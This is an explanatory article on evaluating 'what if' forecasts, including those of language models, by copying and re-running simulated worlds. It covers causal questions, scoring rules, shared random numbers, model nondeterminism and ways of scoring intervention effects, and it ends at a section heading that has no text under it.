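# Testing "what if" forecasts in simulated worlds that can be re-run

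## Why can a "what if" forecast usually not be checked?

A "what if" forecast is a claim about what would happen if somebody did a particular thing, for example that unemployment would fall if the central bank cut rates, or that an epidemic would peak lower if the ministry closed the schools. Governments and firms constantly act on such claims, but the people who make them rarely find out whether they were right. An ordinary forecast resolves when someone establishes what happened. A "what if" forecast compares two courses of events, and only one of them takes place, so the comparison usually cannot be checked. Some researchers therefore test these forecasts in simulated worlds, which an evaluator can copy, alter and continue running.

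In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had not been president in the 1980s. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Counterfactual History* that conservatives thought it probably would have. Liberals thought it probably would not have, and suspected that Reagan had, if anything, slowed the change. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used as an item in an ideology questionnaire.

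More archives would not settle the argument. Both camps agree that a gunman nearly killed Reagan in 1981, so a world without him is easy to imagine, but they disagree about what would have followed from his absence. Documents can show what the Politburo knew and feared while Reagan was in office, but not what it would have done if someone else had been president. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

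At the class where Tetlock said this, a participant asked how anyone could grade forecasts of what would have happened if the United States had not invaded Iraq. Tetlock wondered whether forecasters who foresaw the sectarian conflict that followed the invasion should be trusted more about what would have happened without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that this works only if both forecasts draw on the same knowledge. That seems right, but testing whether skill carries over from one kind of forecast to the other would require scoring forecasts about a history that never happened.

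### Questions with conditions attached

Forecasting platforms have tried asking conditional questions. Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of people on their forecasts of public events, offers "conditional pairs", which are two questions about the same outcome, one assuming that another event happens and one assuming that it does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if not.

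When a condition fails, Metaculus annuls the question and doesn't score it. So if Bing falls short, it scores only the 44%. A forecaster who had answered 90% and 44% would then get the same score as one who had answered 56% and 44%, though they disagree greatly about what Bing's growth would mean for Alphabet. If Bing succeeds, Metaculus scores only the 56%, and nobody sees how Alphabet would have fared against a weaker Bing. Either way, it doesn't score the 12-point gap between the two answers, which is what a strategist would most want to know about.

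Conditional prediction markets refund bets when the condition fails, and the refunds can distort prices. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. Traders bid on each, the organizers flip only the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. She should pay more for B even though she thinks A is more likely to land heads, because if B always lands tails, other traders may well discover this and push its price down, so B isn't flipped and she gets her money back. A commenter objected that this reasoning holds only for bids that do not themselves trigger the flip, so the market may still choose the right coin. Even if the commenter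 is right, the prices of the rejected options are unreliable forecasts.

### Three questions that sound alike

Annulment would matter less if the surviving half of a pair measured the right thing, and often it does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions onto a three-rung ladder, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Applied to forecasts, the rungs are these:

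- An *observational conditional forecast*, in symbols P(Y|X), is the probability of Y among worlds in which X happened by itself. How likely is a civilization to be rich, given that it became a republic?
- An *interventional forecast*, P(Y|do(X)), is the probability of Y when somebody imposes X from outside, whatever would otherwise have decided the matter. How likely is a civilization to end rich if someone makes it a republic?
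- A *counterfactual forecast*, in the strict sense, concerns one run that has already happened, with its own luck kept fixed. This civilization became a republic and ended rich. Would it have ended rich under another government?

An invented example shows the difference. Of 100 civilizations, 50 are strong and 50 are weak. 80% of the strong ones become republics, compared with 20% of the weak ones. Strength also affects wealth, with 70% of the strong civilizations and 30% of the weak ones ending up rich. The form of government has no effect on wealth.

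| | Republics | Rich republics | Others | Rich others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong (50) | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Weak (50) | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All (100) | 50 | 31 | 50 | 19 |

Of the 50 republics, 31 end rich, so P(rich | republic) is 62%. For the other 50 countries, the figure is 38%. If somebody turned all 100 into republics by decree, 35 of the strong and 15 of the weak would end rich, as they would have done anyway, so P(rich | do(republic)) is 50%. The 24-point gap between republics and the rest comes entirely from strength, which makes a country more likely both to be a republic and to end rich. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. A forecaster who answers 62% is right about the observational question but would badly mislead a king deciding whether to make his country a republic.

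The strict counterfactual gives yet another answer. If we change only the government of one of the 31 rich republics and hold its strength and luck fixed, the probability that it still ends rich is 100%, because government has no effect in this world. If we redraw its luck instead, the probability falls to about 66%, because 28 of the 31 were strong and even strong civilizations end poor 30% of the time. We can calculate these answers only because the example's rules are written down. A question about an individual case requires a fully specified causal model, according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), and nobody has one for the Soviet Union.

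Confounding causes the same problem in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) revisits a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had tended to choose the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among those with large stones (73% to 69%). Reweighting each treatment's results to the mix of stones among all 700 patients gives surgery about 83% and the other procedure about 78%. This correction assumes that stone size was the only confounder. The dependable remedy is to assign treatments at random, because random assignment is independent of every confounder, including those nobody has thought of.

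So an evaluator can check a "what if" forecast about a kidney-stone treatment if there are enough patients. Tetlock told the same class that most policy debates don't have such large numbers of cases. There was only one Soviet Union, and nobody could choose at random whether it would face Reagan or another president.

Conditional markets have the same confounding problem. In Dynomight's main example, suppose that Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive of Tesla, so firing him would raise the share price a little, but that the board's chair is rumoured to want to ruin him, even at Tesla's expense. News of his firing would make the rumour more credible, so traders could rationally bet on a lower price if he is fired. The economist Robin Hanson, who defends such markets, had warned in 2013 about decisions that reveal hidden information. In the exchange under Dynomight's post, he argued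 that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional, whichever it is, but he did not claim that prices converge on P(Y|do(X)). His argument therefore does not solve the problem for anyone who wants to know what an action would cause.

### Scoring the forecasts that do resolve

Where an outcome does arrive, the tools for marking a forecast against it are old and well understood. For a yes-or-no question the usual one is the Brier score:

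Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a civilization a 62% chance of ending rich scores (0.62 − 1)² = 0.1444 if it does and (0.62 − 0)² = 0.3844 if it does not. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses this score to compare language models.

Squaring the error has a purpose. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and *strictly proper* if every other answer does worse. The plain distance between p and y fails the test. Someone who believes in a 60% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.48, but by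 claiming 100% she can cut it to 0.40. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is q, the expected penalty works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot control the left-hand term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best only by reporting honestly.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much confusing the republic questions worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an outsider imposes the republic, the true chance of riches is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% expects a score of 0.25, and one who says 62% expects 0.2644. The difference is small, and the mistaken forecaster scores better on any one civilization that ends rich. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 280 independent outcomes. So even if history could be replayed once, the result would be very weak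 evidence about which forecaster was right.

For a number, such as the size of a treasury, the forecaster states a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the marking:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the result will be x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual result y was x or less and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "will it be x or less?" at every threshold x. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a treasury of 100 or 300 gold, and the treasury turns out to hold 300. At every threshold between 100 and 300, she said 50% and the correct answer was no, so her Brier score was 0.25. Multiplying this by the width of 200 gives a CRPS of 50. If she had named a single figure of 200 with certainty, her score would have been 100, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is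 its absolute error, as *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) notes. The CRPS is also strictly proper.

Properness doesn't help when the platform annuls a question, because it concerns the expected score and an annulled forecast has none. A forecaster who is certain that the board will keep its chief executive can give any forecast for what happens if it fires him without changing her expected score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, formally distinguish a forecast's correctness under conditions that can occur from its correctness under conditions that have no chance of occurring. (They call the latter "counterfactual" correctness, a looser sense than the strict one above.) They also cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that scoring rules generally fail to reward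 accuracy about the options not taken when forecasts guide decisions.

### What an unscored claim permits

Experts take advantage of the difficulty of checking "what if" claims, perhaps without noticing. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences of a failed prediction, that the event almost happened or that it will still happen. The first is a counterfactual claim, which no record can refute. Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to check. "If we go down this path, that outcome might happen" is nearly impossible to falsify, because other things never stay equal outside a laboratory and because "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. Tetlock's earlier study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts found self-serving bias in how they reasoned about what could have been.

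Forecasting tournaments prevent much of this for ordinary forecasts by using precise questions and public scores. For the reasons above, they help far less with "what if" forecasts. This matters because people draw lessons from the past by asking what would have worked. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a research programme of the US intelligence community, started from the observation that hardly anyone had measured whether such lessons are right.

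Evaluators of AI models face the same gap. Whether to raise a price or close a school calls for an interventional forecast, and a good record on news events is weak evidence that a language model can supply one. A model that has only learned which things go together will do well on questions about an undisturbed world, where 62% is the correct answer for republics. Testing a model on past events it has not seen avoids the wait for outcomes, but those events still come from the one history that happened. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which introduces a forecasting test set in a computer strategy game, notes that with real-world questions, outcomes take weeks or months, rare events seldom turn up, and counterfactual questions usually go unscored because only one world is realized. Its questions take the same two forms as above, and *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the test, scores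 yes-or-no forecasts by Brier score and numerical ones by CRPS. In the game, though, an evaluator can also open a saved world, change one thing in it and let it run.

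## How does re-running a simulated world give the question an answer?

A player who saves a computer game can open the file twice and make a different move each time. Evaluators test "what if" forecasts in the same way. Suppose the question is whether a civilization will be rich at turn 120 if it becomes a republic at turn 60. The evaluator takes these steps:

1. Run the simulated world to turn 60 and save its full state.
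2. Write a *world report*, which describes the world's state and history up to that turn.
3. Show forecasters the report, tell them that the civilization will become a republic, and collect their probabilities.
4. Copy the saved state and change one thing in the copy, in this case the government. This change is the *intervention*.
5. Run both copies on to turn 120. Each run onward from a saved state is a *rollout*. Rollouts of the untouched copy make up the *baseline branch*, and rollouts of the changed copy make up the *altered branch*.
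6. Read off the treasury in each branch.

The outcome in the altered branch resolves the forecast, and the difference between the two branches estimates the republic's effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses this procedure. The evaluator can run the rollouts before collecting forecasts, as long as the forecasters can't see them.

Both copies start with the same strength, so strength can't explain a difference in wealth the way it did in the invented table of republics. But the evaluator can still introduce other differences by accident. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that copying a state and changing one factor does not by itself prove what caused a difference. Experimenters must still state what they randomized, how often they repeated the run and what the confounders might be. For example, suppose a change of government normally brings a few turns of anarchy. If editing the file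 skips them, the altered branch shows the effect of a republic without the anarchy, but a king deciding whether to make his country a republic would need to know the effect of both.

### What the save must contain

A save is complete if the restored world would run on exactly as the original did. If all the players follow fixed rules, the save needs the state of the world (cities, treasuries, armies) and the state of the random-number generator. The generator starts from a number called the *seed* and computes a long list of numbers that look random, and the simulation takes the next one whenever an outcome depends on chance. The same seed always gives the same list. The save must also record how far down the list the run was, or an army might win a battle in the restored world that it lost in the original.

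When simulated people have memories, a save must include those memories as well as everyone's position. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of a university ceremony with 12,278 people. A language model decides where each person wants to go, based on the person's character, recent exchanges with others and any nearby threat, and a rule-based engine then moves everyone. If a save held only positions, the restored crowd would stand in the right places but have no memory of the warnings it had just received. For a single language model that uses software tools, the save has to reproduce the model's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full history of messages (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*).

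Real saves can be incomplete. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, a save contains the agent's files, its transcript and the facts it had discovered, but not the state of running programs. If the evaluator saved while a program was running, the restored agent's transcript would mention the program, but the program would no longer be running.

### Players that are language models

Even a complete save may not allow exact replay when the players are language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. The output can vary between runs even if a user fixes the seed of these draws, or sets the "temperature" to zero so that the model always takes the most likely token.

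*The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to how servers group requests into batches. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference may change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. Users can't control which other requests share the batch. The hardware also affects the output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often can't control that either. The provider may also replace the model between two rollouts.

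Shah observes that a model replays exactly when it runs locally on one request at a time with a fixed seed. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by using software whose sums do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss in throughput at about 61.5% and concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem. An evaluator who rents a large model from a provider usually can't switch to such software.

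The evaluator can record every answer the model gives and play the record back. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* defines replay as rebuilding the same state from the recorded events, without requiring the model to generate the same words again. Replay is enough to restore turn 60, but not to run the altered branch. The players there meet situations for which no recorded answer exists, so the evaluator has to query the model again.

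She therefore can't use the original run as the baseline and attribute every difference to the intervention, since some would have appeared anyway. She also has to re-run the unaltered copy, preferably over the same period. *RippleCP* runs its paired branches in random order, which should stop a gradual change in the service from biasing the comparison.

Shah describes a related problem in finding which step caused an agent's failure. Shah redraws one decision from the same model and continues the run from there, but this also redraws every later decision. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter simply because the decisive step came after it. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which redrawing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

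### How many rollouts are enough?

One rollout per branch gives a poor answer, even in a perfectly repeatable world. Suppose becoming a republic has no effect, and the civilization ends rich half the time either way. If the evaluator runs each branch once, with independent randomness, there is a 25% chance that only the republic ends rich and a 25% chance that only the non-republic does. So half of such experiments would suggest an effect that does not exist.

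The remedy is to run each branch many times with different seeds and count. If the true probability is p, the frequency in n independent rollouts has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 this gives:

| Rollouts | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.025 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. *ForecastBench-Sim* resolves each question with a single outcome and proposes repeated rollouts as future work.

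The gap between two branches is harder to measure than either frequency, because both contribute error. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the estimated gap, which is the square of its standard error:

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

A is the outcome of an altered rollout, B is the outcome of the baseline rollout paired with it, and n is the number of pairs. If the random events in the two branches are independent, the covariance is zero. With 100 rollouts per branch and p = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is √(0.5/100), or about 0.071. A republic that raised the chance of riches from 50% to 60% would then produce a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

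Giving both members of a pair the same seed can make the estimate much more precise, because it exposes them to the same random events as far as possible. Suppose their outcomes correlate at 0.8. At p = 0.5, this means that 90% of pairs end the same way in both branches. The covariance is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the standard error with 100 pairs falls to √(0.1/100), or about 0.032. The 10-point effect is therefore more than three standard errors from zero. The evaluator would need 500 independent rollouts per branch to match this precision.

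### Why shared seeds stop matching

A seed fixes only the list of random numbers, not what the simulation uses each number for. Buffalo and colleagues show the problem with two people in a simulated epidemic. In the baseline branch, the first random number determines that person 1 catches the disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 catches it. In the altered branch, person 1 is vaccinated, and the same first number leaves them healthy. The simulation has no incubation time to set, so it uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 therefore gets a different random number, although nothing in the model connects the two infections.

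Even a useless vaccine can change what happens later in a simulation. If the program draws an extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number from the one it had in the baseline branch. An evaluator can test for this problem by running an intervention that should change nothing. If the outcomes differ from the baseline, the random numbers are misaligned, although identical outcomes don't prove that they are aligned.

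Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, compared two ways of matching random numbers between branches of an agent-based simulation, in which many individuals follow rules and their actions together produce the result for the population. The ordinary method reuses a seed. Their rebuilt simulator gives each decision by each individual at each time step the same random number in both branches. In a simulation of severe bleeding after childbirth, the branches under the ordinary method lost correlation early, after the first draw that differed. When a prevention package reached 10% of mothers, the new method needed 1/38 as many runs to estimate maternal deaths with the same precision. At 90% coverage, it needed a third as many.

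In their simulation of male circumcision as a protection against HIV, aligned numbers helped less over longer horizons. They cut the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted 24-fold at five years, 2.3-fold at 20 years and 1.4-fold at 50. The remaining loss of correlation is a real effect of the programme, which eventually affects most of the simulated population and leaves the two branches with little in common. Under the ordinary method, a significant number of paired runs seemed to show that continuing circumcision caused infections, but very few did with aligned numbers.

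Buffalo and colleagues stress that each branch still produces the right distribution of outcomes when the random numbers are misaligned, so the average gap is unbiased and, with enough seeds, accurate. But they add that the covariance between the branches' outcomes can turn negative, in which case sharing seeds makes the estimate less precise. It is therefore safer to calculate the standard error from the observed gaps within pairs than to assume that a shared seed has reduced it.

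Buffalo and colleagues' own remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2, day 5". Someone then has to decide which events count as the same. For example, an infectious nurse might see a patient in the baseline branch, while in the altered branch that nurse is away and an equally infectious colleague takes the appointment. The patient gets the same random number in both branches if the label identifies the appointment, but a different one if it identifies the pair of people. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling choice that no one can automate.

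### Average luck and this run's luck

Averaging over seeds answers an interventional question, because each rollout draws new random outcomes after turn 60. A king deciding at turn 60 needs this average, since he can't know which outcomes will occur. To answer a strict counterfactual question, the evaluator has to know which random outcomes occurred in the finished run.

Sometimes a researcher can only infer the simulation's random number from the outcome. In a simulated epidemic, for example, an unvaccinated person might have a 30% risk of infection and a vaccinated person a 10% risk. The simulation draws a random number between 0 and 1 and infects the person if the number is below their risk. Someone about to be vaccinated therefore has a 90% chance of staying healthy. But if an unvaccinated person has already been infected, their number must have been below 0.3. The vaccine would have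 protected them only if the number was at least 0.1, so there is a two in three chance that it would have. If the simulator saved the number and it was 0.2, the researcher knows that the vaccine would have protected them.

This reasoning follows a standard procedure for structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each outcome from its causes and a noise term. The evaluator infers the noise from what happened, changes the action, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise. If the simulator logs its random numbers event by event, the evaluator can look up the noise instead of inferring it. Without such a log, the answer depends on what the evaluator assumes about how noise turns into outcomes.

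Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities change with the action:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Outcome 2 occurred under the original action, and we want to know what would have happened under the other. Suppose the program lays the outcomes' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. Outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 under the original action, so the point lies there. Outcome 3 covers that stretch under the other action, so re-running the program with the same point gives outcome 3. But if the programmer had listed outcome 4 before outcome 3, the answer would be outcome 4. Under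 either action, a given outcome is equally likely in both programs, so we can't tell them apart from data on outcomes.

Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because the other action made it less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with the *Gumbel-max* construction. For each outcome j it draws a noise value gⱼ from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

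log pⱼ + gⱼ

This yields each outcome with its proper probability. To get the counterfactual, one keeps noise values consistent with the observed outcome, inserts the new probabilities and again picks the outcome with the largest value. The outcome can then change only to one whose probability has risen by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, only outcomes 2 and 4 remain possible, with probabilities of 77% and 23%. Oberst and Sontag call this property *counterfactual stability* and acknowledge that no data can test the assumption behind it.

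A simulator always gives an answer to a strict counterfactual, but the answer may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the options. A forecaster reading a world report could not know that order. This is a good reason to test forecasters mainly on interventional questions, whose answers are the same for both programs.

### Rewriting a story with the same luck

The Gumbel-max construction also lets researchers hold a language model's randomness fixed. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use it to draw each token, and they store the state of the random-number generator at every step to recreate the noise later. Reusing the seed alone would not work, because restarting from the middle of a text changes the number of tokens in the input, so each position would no longer get the same noise as before.

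Researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks the Golden Isle and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed the captain's name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, through the captain's years at sea and the legend that the island grants a wish. It then diverged as well, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

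Across 4,000 altered outputs from each of two models, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original. But in the story, changing a name still changed the ending. An evaluator who alters one offer in a simulated negotiation should therefore expect some of what follows to come from the model's sensitivity to wording, even when the noise is reused. Shah considers it hard to share random numbers between conversations that have diverged, and leaves the problem for later work.

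Chatzi and colleagues also report a criticism of the construction. Haugh and Singal have shown that counterfactual stability sometimes permits counterfactuals it should exclude, and they argue that its use needs to be justified case by case.

The method requires control over how the model draws its tokens. If nobody recorded the random noise used in those draws, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to sample noise values that could have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing, where the process that produced the text can't be accessed. In both cases, the sampled noise fits the text but may differ from the noise that actually produced it.

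### What a learned model of the world leaves out

All this assumes that the evaluator has the simulator's code. A *world model*, which learns from records to predict what follows an action, can't always replace that code. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer strict counterfactuals unaided, however much data it has.

The proof relies on the records never showing two actions under the same luck. Let the luck U be a random number between 0 and 1, and let action A always produce the outcome U. In one world, action B also produces U. In another, B produces 1 − U. Either way, B's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the records look the same. But if A has just produced 0.9, B would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. An evaluator with the code can find out which by running B with the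 same U.

Extra assumptions make it possible to estimate the outcome that wasn't observed. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat pushed by a hidden current. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres on heading A and 6 on heading B. The boat takes heading A and travels 12, so the current evidently added 2 metres. Assuming it would have added the same distance on heading B, the estimate for B is 6 plus 2, or 8 metres. In four simulated physical systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactuals without this correction and 86–96% with it.

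The correction works when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. It can fail in collisions, or when the disturbance scales the action, such as a worn motor delivering only a fraction of the power requested. There is little reason to expect it to work over 60 turns of a strategy game, where a republic's effect on the treasury may depend on whether a neighbour invades.

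## How should a forecast about an altered world be scored?

A Brier score comparing a forecast with the outcome in the altered branch mixes luck, knowledge of the world as it was, and knowledge of what the intervention changed. To separate these, the evaluator has to choose what to compare the forecast with, and different choices can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

### One outcome or a frequency

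Call the forecast f and the event's true probability in the simulator p. As before, averaging the Brier score over both possible outcomes splits it into the event's own uncertainty and the forecaster's error:

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The last term, (f − p)², is the forecaster's *excess*. If p is 0.65, the unavoidable part is 0.2275, and a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to it.

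With real events nobody can separate the two parts, because, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out, we observe outcomes but never the true probabilities. In a simulated world, the evaluator can run N rollouts and compare f with the frequency of the event among them. The expected squared difference is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)/N

One rollout gives the ordinary Brier score. A hundred rollouts cut the noise from 0.2275 to about 0.0023, and the evaluator can estimate and subtract most of what remains. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about machine-learning experiments, similarly repeated 24 experiments nine times each with fresh seeds to estimate the error that no forecaster could avoid.

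To find out which of two forecasters is better overall, running many worlds once is more efficient than running a few worlds many times, because adding worlds averages out differences between questions as well as luck. Re-running the same world makes more sense when each new question takes a lot of work. A person answering *ForecastBench-Sim* has to read a report of roughly 300 lines with six maps, but another hundred rollouts add no work for that person. Re-running a world is also the only way to learn how wrong a forecaster was on a particular question.

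Scoring against the frequency removes the effect of luck after the save, but a forecaster can still score worse for not knowing something the world report leaves out. For example, two equally common worlds might have identical reports, even though one contains a hidden enemy army. If the civilization ends rich in 90% of rollouts from one world and 30% from the other, the best forecast from the report is 60%, which has an excess of 0.09 in both worlds. So an excess above zero doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly.

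### The level or the effect

Suppose a civilization has a 0.60 chance of ending rich if left alone and a 0.65 chance if it becomes a republic. Two forecasters answer both questions:

| | Baseline branch | Altered branch | Effect | Excess in altered branch | Squared error of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | | |
| Forecaster A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
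| Forecaster B | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.0100 | 0 |

When forecasts are scored on the level in the altered branch, A wins with a quarter of B's excess, even though A predicts that the republic makes no difference. B predicts the effect exactly but loses because B was too pessimistic about this civilization from the start.

A forecaster's error in the altered branch is the error about the baseline plus the error about the effect. When interventions have small effects, the level score therefore mostly measures how well forecasters know the undisturbed world. The two errors can also cancel. If the true probability is 0.60 in the baseline and 0.65 in the altered branch, a forecaster who says 0.50 and 0.65 gets a perfect level score despite predicting an effect of 0.15, three times the true one.

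Which score matters depends on who is using the forecast. A king deciding whether to found a republic needs to know the effect, so B is the better adviser. His treasurer, who must plan next year's spending after the king has decided, needs to know the level and should listen to A. Neither score can replace the other, since a forecaster who said 0.05 and 0.10 would also have the effect exactly right.

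In real experiments, a model that predicts outcomes fairly accurately can still misjudge the effects of an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, or to none. Three language models predicted each person's answers. Their average error on the answers was 1.07 times that of two regression models fitted to human data, but their average error on the interventions' effects was 2.10 times that of the regression models (about 9 percentage points compared with 4).

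The language models were small and old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The results on the choice of score are more worrying, because tuning a forecaster to predict the level of an outcome may make it worse at predicting an intervention's effect. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that best fitted those people's answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt, which that test did not consistently favour, improved them in eight of nine.

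Effects are harder to measure than levels, though. B beats A on the effect score only if the measured effect is above 0.025, halfway between their claims. With 100 independent rollouts per branch, this happens about 64% of the time. With 100 pairs whose outcomes correlate at 0.8 because they share random numbers, it happens about 79% of the time, and with 500 such pairs, about 97%. An evaluator with only a few rollouts per question should average effect scores over many questions before ranking forecasters.

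Scoring an effect's direction separately from its size also helps. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests how well models predict how much a proposed idea will change a program's score. The models predicted the direction considerably better than the size, which all of them underestimated. Some of this underestimation may be sensible caution, since a forecaster who is unsure how large an effect is minimizes squared error by predicting a value in the middle of the plausible range.

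### Intervention gain

*ForecastBench-Sim* asks whether a forecaster makes good use of the news that an intervention will take place. The forecaster answers once without hearing of it (f₀) and once after hearing of it (f₁), and the evaluator scores both answers against the outcome y₁ in the altered branch:

intervention gain = (f₀ − y₁)² − (f₁ − y₁)²

A positive gain means that the news brought the forecast closer to what happened. For numerical questions, the CRPS can replace the squared differences. Because the forecasts before and after the news, f₀ and f₁, are scored against the same outcome, the error due to chance, p₁(1 − p₁), cancels on average. Here p₁ is the true probability in the altered branch, and the expected gain is (f₀ − p₁)² − (f₁ − p₁)².

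This sounds like a measure of causal insight, but it depends heavily on where the forecaster started. Here are A and B again, with two worse forecasters and a perfect one:

| | Before the news | After the news | Excess in altered branch | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0100 | +0.0125 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | +0.0400 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.2025 | +0.1000 |
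| Perfect | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 | +0.0025 |

D has the largest gain, but its forecast is still 45 points from the truth. C wrongly believes that a republic makes riches less likely, but it gains anyway because this mistake lowers a baseline forecast that was far too high. The perfect forecaster gains almost nothing because it had almost nothing to correct. A positive gain therefore shows only that the news helped this forecaster on these questions. Ranking forecasters by gain would be a mistake unless their baseline forecasts were about equally good.

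### The forecast that nothing changes

A forecaster who claims to know what an intervention does should beat one who ignores it. To simulate the second forecaster, the evaluator can use the baseline branch's frequency, here 0.60, as the forecast for the altered branch. The excess of this forecast is the square of the true effect, or 0.0025, the same as A's. B does not beat it when scored on the level, but beats it easily when scored on the effect.

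The test is strict because no real forecaster knows the baseline frequency. A milder version reuses the forecaster's own baseline answer instead, and the intervention gain is the margin by which the forecast beats that answer.

According to *Diversity by Design* (2025), models trained to predict how cells respond to altered genes often score worse on common measures than a forecast that always gives the average of all the altered cells, whichever gene was altered. The paper recommends giving more weight to the genes that respond and reporting each model's score beside the scores of uninformative forecasts and of a repeat of the experiment. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that, in one set of drug-response data, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of models.

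In a simulated world, a second batch of rollouts from the altered state serves as the repeated experiment and shows how good a score could be. The test should also include some interventions that have large effects and some that have none. If every intervention had a large effect, a forecaster could score well by always predicting a large change.

### Placebo wording

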